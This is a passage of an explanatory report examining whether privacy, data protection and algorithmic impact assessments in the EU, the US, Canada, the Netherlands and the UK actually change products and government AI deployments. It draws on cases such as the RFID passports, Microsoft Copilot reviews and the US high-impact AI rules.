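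The quality of the exchange may matter too. Stanford's panel includes specialists who can discuss a project with its researchers. When an earth scientist explained why one of the panel's questions did not apply to sea-level research, the panel accepted the answer. At ICLR, two of the three interviewees thought reviewers had misjudged their papers, and people are less likely to redesign a project because of criticism they consider mistaken.

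Stanford's panel also loses its leverage once HAI has released the money. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for researchers to report briefly each year on changes that affected their ethics statements. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not list the promised safeguards among its contents. Some of those promises may have disappeared, as the ICLR concessions did. Comparing the ethics statements with the projects' later papers would be a straightforward way to check.

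## Do privacy impact assessments change products and systems?

An organisation that writes a privacy impact assessment usually reviews its own project, whereas a panel of colleagues reviews Stanford researchers' projects before they receive funding. EU law requires the organisation to consult a regulator only if a high risk remains. Assessments have had the clearest effects when a powerful customer used them in negotiations. Dutch public buyers, for example, advised against using Microsoft's AI assistant until the company reduced the risks they had found. In the US, two agencies with the same legal duty wrote very different assessments of similar radio chips, but the agency with the poor assessment made the better-documented design changes.

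### The steps under EU law

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The uses it lists are large-scale monitoring of public places, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects. A separate EU directive covers police work and imposes a similar duty, so the steps for the city's face-matching cameras would be much the same.

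The city's staff start by mapping what data the system collects, why, who receives it and how long they keep it. They trace each face image from the camera to the matching software, then to an officer's phone if there is a match, and to the supplier's server, where it stays for thirty days. This can reveal practices nobody deliberately chose, such as the supplier using the images to improve its product.

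The assessors then test necessity and proportionality. Necessity means that the city could not achieve its purpose with less intrusion, and proportionality means that the benefit justifies the intrusion that remains. If the cameras exist to alert officers to wanted people, a face that matches nobody has no further use, so storing it for thirty days fails the necessity test. The same test could also end the project if the police could find the same people without cameras.

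Next, the staff rate the risks to the people being scanned, not to the city. The GDPR does not prescribe a scale, but many organisations combine likelihood with severity. The staff then choose safeguards and rate each risk again, as in this invented example.

| Risk to passers-by | First rating | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal stored faces | High | Delete every face that does not match, at once | Low |
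| Officers stop the wrong person | High | Require a closer match before an alert | Medium |
| People stay away from protests for fear of being identified | High | Put up signs near the cameras | High |

Because of the last row, the city must either consult the regulator under Article 36 or change the plan again, perhaps by keeping the cameras away from protests. It must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate" and revisit the assessment if the risks change. Ignoring these duties can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

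The final rating is the weak point. The city's own staff decide whether the risk to protesters is high or medium, and they have to consult the regulator only if they rate it high. A team with a launch date to meet has an obvious reason to choose medium.

### What the proposed EU reform would change

These duties are still in force, but the EU is considering changes to them. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported a day later that final talks could start only once the Parliament had agreed its own position (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

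The proposal's changes to impact assessments mainly affect when one is compulsory and how organisations carry it out. National regulators currently draw up their own lists of activities that do or do not need an assessment. The Commission wants EU-wide lists, a common template and a common method. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, would prepare them, but the Commission could change them before adopting them.

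In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions) welcome common rules but want the regulators to have the final say. They point out that the Commission would otherwise help decide when it must assess its own systems. They also want the method to be a guided process, not "a mere documentation or checklist exercise".

The European Data Protection Board published a draft template for data protection impact assessments on 14 April 2026, with set fields meant to prompt complete answers at each stage (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*). A standard form makes omissions easier to spot, though it may also be easier to complete without much thought.

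Sellers have started supplying forms too. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public bodies assessing the company's own AI assistant. It broadly follows a sample from Ireland's regulator and states that customers remain responsible for meeting the law. Microsoft knows how its product works, so the template could save a small council a lot of research, but it also lets the seller influence which questions the buyer asks.

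The reform would also give organisations more reason to avoid a "high risk" rating. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, compares the current and proposed wording. Organisations would have to tell regulators about a data breach only if it was likely to create a high risk. They could also leave out some of the information they now give people about their data, unless the processing was likely to be high-risk. EDRi opposes both changes. The EDPB and EDPS support the higher threshold for breaches, partly because some regulators can receive thousands of notifications a year, including some about minor breaches.

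### Two US agencies with the same duty

US federal agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments (PIAs) since the E-Government Act of 2002. In its guidance, the White House's budget office tells them to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and safeguards, and justify the final design. They must also state which choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". If agencies reported those choices fully, researchers would know much more about what assessments change.

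*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two agencies handled this duty. Both wanted to use radio frequency identification (RFID), in which a device reads data from a small chip by radio.

The State Department wanted to put an RFID chip in US passports to store the information on the data page and a digital copy of the photograph. Someone nearby could secretly read the chip, which is called "skimming", and learn who the holder was, or at least that the holder was American. Officials had discussed skimming internally by January 2003, but the published privacy impact assessment was a page and a half long and didn't mention RFID or any privacy risk. The department commissioned tests of the passport's vulnerability only in February 2005, several months after completing the assessment.

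That same month the department published its proposed rule, in which it said the data did not need encryption because anyone could already read them on the printed page. After criticism of the passport's security and privacy risks, the department added three protections in the final rule: shielding in the cover, a code to lock the chip against unauthorised readers, and encryption of the radio signal. The passport launched a year later than planned.

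US-VISIT was the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) programme for recording the arrival and departure of foreign visitors. DHS planned to put radio tags in the forms that visitors carried across land borders. Each tag would hold only a number linked to the traveller's record in a database, so a stranger who scanned it would not get a name or photograph.

Bamberger and Mulligan cite two US-VISIT assessments, of eight and 33 pages, that described the system, its data flows, and the privacy threats and safeguards. DHS did not have to conduct them, because the budget office let agencies decide whether to extend assessments to foreigners. The DHS chief privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups. Bamberger and Mulligan report that DHS took account of the issues these groups raised when it wrote later assessments and settled the final design, but they do not identify a feature that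 DHS changed as a result.

| | Electronic passport | US-VISIT radio tags |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A page and a half, with no privacy risks | Eight and 33 pages, with threats and safeguards |
| Proposed design | Personal details and photograph, without encryption | A number linked to a database |
| What happened | Shielding, a locking code and encryption added | Cancelled in 2007 |
| Main reason | Criticism of security and privacy risks | The tags could not do their job |

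The passport therefore clearly changed in substance, but the assessment did little to cause that change. A better assessment might have led to more changes. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that public comments on a nearly finished system tend to produce minor revisions, and in this case the department never examined whether a radio chip was the right technology.

It is harder to tell whether the privacy assessment contributed to the cancellation of the US-VISIT tags. Congress's auditors reported in January 2007 that the tags had technical problems and could not establish whether the person leaving was the one who had entered. The next month, DHS announced that it was dropping the tags because they could not meet this main objective. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment process "greatly facilitated" the scrutiny that led to this decision, along with attention from Congress, the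 public and an advisory committee. That is plausible, but the tags' technical failings might have ended the project without any privacy review.

The timing was not ideal either. DHS says it published the first assessment on 4 January 2004, when US-VISIT began operating. But officials kept returning to the subject. DHS's *Authentication of ePassports Privacy Impact Assessment* (2006) lists six earlier US-VISIT assessments, including one from July 2005 on departures. Route Fifty's *Serious about privacy* (2004) named the programme among high-profile projects that had repeatedly worked to improve their privacy reviews.

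### Why the two agencies behaved differently

Bamberger and Mulligan give most weight to the position of the DHS privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. Congress had created her job. She was on the senior team of the department's head, Tom Ridge, reported directly to him and had his support. She also insisted on reporting to Congress without the usual White House clearance, which let her warn colleagues that outsiders would hear about problems. At the State Department, an assistant secretary with many other duties was responsible for privacy.

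Kelly also assembled a staff of lawyers, technologists, government insiders and experts in implementation and education, and placed privacy staff in the units that ran programmes, including a privacy officer for US-VISIT. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that this mix of expertise suited the assessment, because a lawyer alone may not see how a different chip or database would affect people's privacy.

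Bamberger and Mulligan's third explanation is that an advisory committee of outside experts questioned DHS officials about particular projects. People tend to prepare for objections when they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. But DHS announced the committee's first members in February 2005, after both of the assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan describe, so the committee could have influenced the later testing and the cancellation but not the assessments.

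The comparison has other limits, which Bamberger and Mulligan partly acknowledge by calling their lessons tentative. It covers one project at each agency. DHS was also a new department whose practices were not yet settled, which probably made it easier for a privacy office to establish itself. Some of the account of Kelly's influence comes from an interview with Kelly.

Events after she left support the emphasis on people and status. The legal duty to write assessments stayed the same, but her post was vacant for ten months, and Bamberger and Mulligan describe her successor as less assertive and less experienced in privacy policy. A new secretary meanwhile moved authority over privacy policy towards a central office.

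Agencies faced little outside pressure over their assessments. They had to submit them to the budget office with their funding requests, which could have given that office considerable leverage. But the office left privacy to an analyst with little power to challenge anyone, and it encouraged agencies to publish their assessments only after their budgets were final. Environmental assessments also had a patchy start in the 1970s, but they gained influence when a White House council issued detailed guidelines and judges began blocking projects whose assessments were inadequate. By 2008, nobody had challenged a federal privacy impact assessment in court.

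### Why completion figures mislead

The budget office tracked how many assessments agencies had completed. Bamberger and Mulligan cite its 2006 figures, which show that 16% of the federal systems that needed an assessment lacked a complete or current one, and that 12% of agencies had no written procedures for some part of the process.

| Agency | Covered systems without a compliant assessment |
|---|---|
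| Department of Homeland Security | 76% |
| Department of Defense | 63% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 52% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 50% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 43% |
| Department of Transportation | 17% |

DHS, which served as the good example in the comparison, had the worst completion figure in this table. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its covered systems, an impossible result that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology. Anyone who judged the two agencies by completion alone would have concluded that State took privacy more seriously than DHS.

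The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the US Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 pages at DHS (CDT 2008). The group called the passport assessment "woefully inadequate" and said it had complained to the secretary of state in May 2007 but never received a reply. Two pages leave little room to describe a national identity document, its risks and the alternatives, although a long assessment can also be poor.

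These figures are twenty years old, and they come from agencies reporting on themselves. Europe has no direct equivalent, because the GDPR does not require organisations to register or publish their assessments. Regulators can count the organisations that consult them under Article 36, but a low count could mean that most organisations had reduced their risks, underrated them or never written an assessment. To tell these apart, someone would have to sample high-risk systems and compare each assessment with the system in use.

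### Dutch assessments of office software

The Dutch government and Dutch universities have assessed software on behalf of many public bodies at once and published the results. Consultants from the firm Privacy Company did much of the technical work, including examining the data that programs send back to their makers.

The assessment of Microsoft Office in November 2018 found eight high risks. Microsoft was collecting detailed information about how individuals used programs such as Word and Outlook, without properly informing them. The company then gave customers a setting to limit this collection and accepted stricter contract terms on what it could do with the data. In July 2019, a new assessment found no remaining high risks in the desktop programs if organisations applied the recommended settings. The government still advised against the web and mobile versions. Microsoft later extended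 similar contract terms to its business customers worldwide.

Negotiations with Google over Workspace, its package of email and office programs, left eight high risks unresolved in early 2021, and the Dutch government asked the national data protection authority for advice. The authority recommended that schools stop using the package unless Google fixed the problems before the next school year. In July 2021 Google agreed to contractual and technical changes, including tighter limits on its use of customers' data.

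The most recent dispute concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and documents. Two public buyers carried out the assessment: SLM, which negotiates with large technology suppliers for the central government, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. Their assessment, published in December 2024, identified four high risks.

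PrivacyWeb's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* reports that SURF advised schools, universities and research institutes not to use Copilot for the time being because of privacy risks. It was unclear what Microsoft collected and stored about people's use of Copilot, and users who asked for their own data received incomplete and incomprehensible answers. Copilot was also likely to generate false statements about people, which users might not notice because they trusted it too much.

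PrivacyWeb's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reports that the central government's buyers and the municipalities' information security service gave similar advice. Microsoft's contract with the government allowed it to handle personal data only on its customers' instructions, but the assessment found that it was also processing data for its own purposes.

| Date | Finding | Advice or conclusion |
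|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Four high risks | Do not use Copilot for now |
| September 2025 | Two medium and nine low risks | Amber light for education |
| May 2026 | The four original high risks mitigated or reduced | Responsible use remains possible |

PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) attributes the September update to extensive negotiations between the two buyers and Microsoft. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) says Microsoft had taken measures against all four high risks but had not received a green light for every one. This update covered only paid education licences. The May 2026 result comes from Microsoft's own account, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), and Microsoft has an interest in presenting the result favourably.

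A risk rating can fall without any change to the product. If Microsoft explains more clearly what it stores, the risk from poor transparency falls even though Copilot works as before. The clearer explanation is still useful, because a university can't assess a system it doesn't understand. But the count of medium and low risks doesn't show whether Microsoft made a substantive change, such as shortening a storage period, or only described the existing period more clearly. The strongest evidence of a changed product is still the setting that Microsoft added to Office.

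### Was it the document or the buyer?

Both seem to have been necessary. The assessments gave the negotiators specific demands, backed by technical tests showing that Office was sending particular data to Microsoft. Microsoft could easily have answered a general complaint about privacy with an assurance instead of a remedy.

One school's critical report gives a vendor little reason to redesign a global product. SLM and SURF, however, negotiated for much of the Dutch public sector and could advise all those customers not to buy. De Ranitz explains in *Microsoft Update*, on Microsoft's website, that the central assessment supports the two buyers in procurement and helps individual institutions write their own assessments. A small college could therefore benefit from changes it could not have obtained alone.

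The Dutch government was already a large Microsoft customer before 2018, so its buying power alone cannot explain why Office changed in 2019. The assessment was new, but so was the GDPR, which had taken effect six months earlier and made it riskier for public bodies to use software that broke the rules. In the Google case, the regulator's warning and the approaching school year added to the pressure. Both companies made changes after a buyer had documented a problem and threatened not to use their products, but these histories can't show how much each factor contributed.

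This approach also has drawbacks for buyers. Universities that followed SURF's advice went without Copilot for at least nine months, and some of their staff may have used other AI tools instead that nobody had assessed.

### Bridges and the assessment as evidence

Someone without buying power may be able to use an assessment in court, as Edward Bridges did when he challenged South Wales Police over its facial recognition cameras. The High Court accepted the force's data protection impact assessment in 2019, but the Court of Appeal found it deficient in August 2020.

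The Court of Appeal faulted the assessment for assuming from the outset that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. As a result, the assessment could not properly evaluate the risks of giving officers so much discretion, or propose safeguards against them, as the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 required.

Bridges would probably have obtained a declaration of unlawfulness even if the police had never had to write an assessment. The judges found the assessment defective largely because of the gaps in the force's rules, and those gaps were a separate ground on which he won.

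The assessment had not restrained the police before the legal challenge. They used the cameras for years while it contained the mistaken assumption, and correcting it took a lawsuit and an appeal. After the judgment, South Wales Police adopted more detailed rules on locations and watchlists, and joined London's Metropolitan Police in commissioning independent tests of the software's accuracy across demographic groups. The force then resumed using live face matching.

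## Do algorithmic impact assessments change what governments deploy?

South Wales Police had to assess its cameras because they processed personal data. An algorithmic impact assessment looks beyond privacy to effects on people's rights, health and income. Canada and the United States require one for certain systems in their national governments. In Canada, a department's answers produce a score that determines some of the safeguards it needs. US agencies must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards. When the US deadline arrived in April 2026, agencies retired a few systems and relabelled others so that the rules no longer applied. Public records rarely show whether an assessment contributed to either change.

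### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's form covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, called mitigation. Each answer is worth a set number of points. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to a mitigation score of at most 77.

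The form then calculates a current score, which is the raw score, reduced by 15% if the department has earned at least 80% of the available mitigation points. This score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, which determine some of the department's duties under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
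|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | Not required | The system alone |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Required | The system alone |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Required | A person |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Required | A person |

In a peer review, experts chosen by the department examine the system. Departments also have duties at every level, such as getting legal advice before development starts, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions. No score leads to an outright ban.

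Systems at the lowest impact level face few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a raw score of 30, which is Level I, to a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review, notify the people affected or analyze the effects on different groups.

### What a 15% deduction means

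Suppose a department wants software to decide disability claims, and its risk answers add up to 93 points, or 55%. The deduction requires 61.6 mitigation points, so the department needs at least 62.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 55% | 55% |
| Share of mitigation points | 79% | 81% |
| Deduction | None | 15% of the raw score |
| Current score | 55% | 46.75% |
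| Impact level | III | II |

The Secretariat's wording could also mean a deduction of 15 percentage points, which would leave 40%, but the system would be rated Level II either way.

The software is the same in both columns and makes the same mistakes. The level is lower only because the department reported slightly more mitigation. That mitigation may be valuable. The questions cover audit trails, reasons for decisions, appeals and biased data, and adding an appeal process would substantively change how the department uses the software. In Canada's process, though, the department fills in the form itself, and similar tools from Dubai and Ghana also rely on self-assessment (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

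Moving from Level III to Level II also removes a safeguard, because the software may then make the final decision on each claim without a person. Defenders could answer that this is how an incentive should work, because a department that builds in protections early gets lighter duties. But only systems with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can fall from Level III to Level II. A system with a score of 70% would drop to 59.5% and stay at Level III, so its owners would gain nothing from the extra mitigation points.

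The scoring has other odd effects. Consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score zero for it and still reach 87%. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, which on a risk question is the least risky answer. If the disability team did not know about problems worth nine points, its raw score would be 84 (49.7%) instead of 93, and the system would be placed at Level II.

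The Secretariat also had to decide how much each subject should count. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people up to 52. Even the worst possible answers about a system's impact and the type of decision total only 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A harmful system would usually score points elsewhere, for example by using sensitive data, but its effects on people alone cannot put it in the high-impact range.

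### What outsiders can learn from the Canadian forms

Departments should complete the form at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Comparing the two versions would be a simple way to look for design changes. If only the second version described an appeal process, a researcher could ask the team why it had added one. But departments are only required to publish the final results, so readers can't tell which safeguards were added after the first assessment.

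The assessment form must be published before a system goes into production, but publishing it a day before launch leaves outsiders no time to object. A consultation paper, the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed the timing of release among the scheme's challenges.

Later versions of an assessment may be more informative, because a series of published forms for one system could show whether the department expanded or dropped safeguards after launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a department significantly modifies a system it developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Departments must also update their forms on a schedule.

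### The US rules for high-impact AI

The US rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also oversees federal privacy assessments. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Just Security, from December 2024 agencies had to report which of their AI systems affected people's rights or safety and adopt minimum safeguards for them. They had to stop using any system they could not make compliant.

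The Trump administration replaced this memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo kept many of the safeguards but changed which systems need them. The Biden rules applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the current rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, job, benefits or safety.

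An agency must test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment has to cover:

- the system's purpose and expected benefits, compared with the existing process
- the quality of its data and whether they suit the purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned safeguards
- costs, and a schedule for reassessment

Someone in the agency who did not work on the system then reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign the document, but the memo does not give the reviewer a veto. Agencies also have to monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer appeals.

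An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB lists purposes it presumes are high-impact, but an official can argue in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition.

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their safeguards or "safely discontinue" the AI. On paper, this makes the US rules stronger than Canada's, but the agency classifies its own system, writes the assessment and decides whether it has complied. OMB also states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone in Edward Bridges's position would probably struggle to use it to challenge a poor assessment in court.

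### What agencies had finished before the deadline

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of the data agencies reported for 2025, counts 445 high-impact uses among 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies reported a finished impact assessment for 37 of the 445 and an unfinished one for 91. They gave no answer for the other 317. Some of these uses were not yet in operation and did not need an assessment, so not all the missing assessments were overdue. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards.

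US immigration officers use Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The app went into operation on 20 May 2025, according to the DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial copy of the Department of Homeland Security's inventory. In January 2026, FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that officers were using the app while its impact assessment was unfinished and the agency had not yet identified its potential impacts. An assessment completed that late could still lead to limits on the app, but it could not have influenced the decision to launch it.

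The FBI had not completed the required assessments for any of its nine high-impact AI uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

### What they stopped, waived and relabelled

In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had responded (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Homeland Security did not publish its update until July. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) compared that update with the January version. The table combines the changes from the two articles.

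| Agency | What it did | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four deployed high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment | Stopped, if staff no longer use them |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Stopped |
| Homeland Security | Retired three high-impact uses | Stopped |
| Homeland Security | Moved a licence plate tool back to a pilot | Unclear |
| Homeland Security | Downgraded at least two uses | Reclassified |
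| Energy | Downgraded two deployed uses | Reclassified |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Downgraded a records management system | Reclassified |
| Energy | Waived independent review for one tool | Waived |

By this count, agencies stopped eight high-impact uses, equal to about 2% of the 445, reclassified at least five and granted one waiver. The real number of stopped uses is probably higher. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards, and NASA said it had removed such uses, but neither said how many.

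Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the rules stopped a deployment. It filled in the compliance information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others around the deadline. Withdrawing those four exempted them from the requirements, so the department had a clear motive connected to the rules. But the withdrawals changed nothing of substance if the department only updated their status in a spreadsheet and doctors kept using them.

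The Homeland Security retirements are harder to connect to the rules. One of the retired tools was Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019. It rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. If she is right, the agency might have dropped it even without an assessment.

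The single waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the tool did not need a waiver because the Energy Department had classified it as not high-impact. Agencies may be using few waivers because reclassifying a tool is easier. For each waiver, the chief AI officer must report to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

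Statements of compliance also need checking. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and nobody had completed the independent review.

### How a use stops being high-impact

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the Biden rules, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses that had not been flagged gained the label. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

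Some of these judgements are sensible. For example, the two uses that the Energy Department downgraded in April included Microsoft's Copilot, and a general office assistant is not usually used to decide anyone's rights. But "principal basis" is hard to apply to a tool that informs a human decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

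Agencies were downgrading systems before the definition changed. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that in 2024 Homeland Security first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then lowered the rating of several immigration tools and ended with 20%. The narrower definition has given agencies another reason to downgrade systems, but they already had an incentive to do so.

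Reclassification can also remove information. In July 2026, Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the fields listing its safeguards. ICE deleted the same fields for its licence plate tool when it moved the tool back to a pilot, ten months after it became operational. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that "the file gets thinner" as soon as the department decides a system carries less risk. Bowman was more positive about the Transportation Security Administration, which raised its rating for a screening tool and described the safeguards.

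### The personnel office's advice on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that they could usually treat several uses of AI in hiring as not high-impact, including writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM wanted to reassure "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed any AI in hiring needed the full set of safeguards.

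OMB lists employment decisions among the purposes it presumes to be high-impact, so OPM had to explain why most hiring tools would fall outside the definition. It argued that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official has supplied a separate justification. On this view, the AI's output is not the principal basis for the decision, even if the official agrees with all of it.

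This argument depends on how carefully the official reads. Someone with 400 applications and an AI summary of each may never open the ones the software rated poorly. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job even when the safeguards don't apply to it. OPM itself reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit a tool, which weakens the case for avoiding the label, since an agency could test the tool and keep using it.

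A month earlier, Homeland Security had reported retiring a résumé screening tool that ICE introduced in January 2026. The department had labelled it high-impact. Under OPM's reading, another agency could conclude that a similar tool needed no impact assessment.

### What the inspectors general found

Inspectors general, the watchdogs within US agencies, can see records that the public cannot. In September 2026, one of them examined AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of five AI uses had documents describing how staff had tested the data.

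IRS staff said in interviews that they had carried out the checks but had not prioritized documenting them. Even if that is true, the official who accepts the risk is supposed to rely on the assessment, and an undocumented check cannot inform that decision or help the next team repeat it. The IRS said it would complete assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to comply or stop. The inspector general recommended that the IRS follow the rules, and FedScoop does not report that the IRS suspended any of the tools in the meantime.

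The public would have trouble noticing such delays. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active uses of AI in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's inventory omitted a model it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the model was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

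The agency listed no high-impact uses, so it had no missing assessments, and a simple compliance count made it look better than Veterans Affairs, which had 215 uses to account for. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The finding could therefore lead to safeguards for the fraud model, although someone outside the project had to notice the problem first.

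### Who decides what counts as an impact?

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which are the effects that an assessment recognises and evaluates. Impacts stand in for harms, and people have to choose which impacts to assess. They may choose an impact because engineers can measure it or because a regulator has asked about it. Their choice limits what the assessment can find.

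In the city with face-matching cameras, the supplier can measure how often the software confuses two people, but residents who stay away from a protest for fear of being identified are much harder to count. If the assessment includes only the error rate, a more accurate system will pass even though it may frighten more people away.

The Canadian scoring rules and the American definition both involve choices of this kind. The Canadian rules give slightly more weight to questions about data than to questions about impact, and the American "principal basis" test leaves out many tools that influence a decision without settling it. Metcalf and colleagues want people at risk of harm, along with experts from several fields, to help define impacts so that the definitions better match what people experience. They do not conclude that governments should abandon assessments.

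A defender of the existing forms can reply that somebody always has to choose what to count, and that a public form lets outsiders contest the choice. The US inventories offer some support for this. Bowman could criticise the deleted safeguards and Wirtschafter could identify the 32 downgrades because Homeland Security had published both versions. But no agency is known to have restored a high-impact label because of the publication of the lists or the criticism.

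The reply also fails when the assessment is secret. In March 2026 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group asked the Environmental Protection Agency for records about its use of AI, including tools for screening chemicals. The agency withheld its final impact assessments for high-impact tools, citing a legal privilege that protects internal deliberations. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) announced an appeal in September.

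Keeping the assessments secret may let officials write more frankly, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the risks in them with the tools the agency deployed. The agency's legal argument implies that the assessments were part of its deliberations, but without that comparison, it is weak evidence that they influenced anything.

### An ethics committee for police algorithms

West Midlands Police, a large English force, uses a committee as well as forms to review its data projects. The force and its elected police and crime commissioner set up the data ethics committee in 2019. Its members question the analysts about a proposal and can then support it, ask for changes or more information, or advise against it. The committee publishes its minutes. It cannot veto a project, because the chief constable decides what the force does.

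The committee's best-known rejection concerned Most Serious Violence, a system for predicting who would commit gun or knife crime. West Midlands Police was leading its development as part of a government-funded national project. *Wired* reported in August 2020 that the developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75%, but accuracy fell sharply when they corrected a coding error. The committee unanimously rejected the proposal to continue. The police, who had never used the system in their operations, stopped developing it in that form.

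This outcome is clearer than most of the American ones, because the minutes record a proposal and a refusal, and the work then stopped. But the committee may not be the reason it stopped. The developers had found the error themselves, and a force has little reason to keep a prediction tool that is usually wrong. Rejecting an accurate system on ethical grounds would be stronger evidence of the committee's influence.

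The minutes also record projects that the committee approved or sent back for more work. When analysts return with a fuller explanation, they may have changed the model or only described it better. Marion Oswald, the law professor who chaired the committee, has also led academic research on it. That gave the researchers good access, but it means the main evaluation is not fully independent.

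## Do technology companies' ethics reviews stop or alter products?

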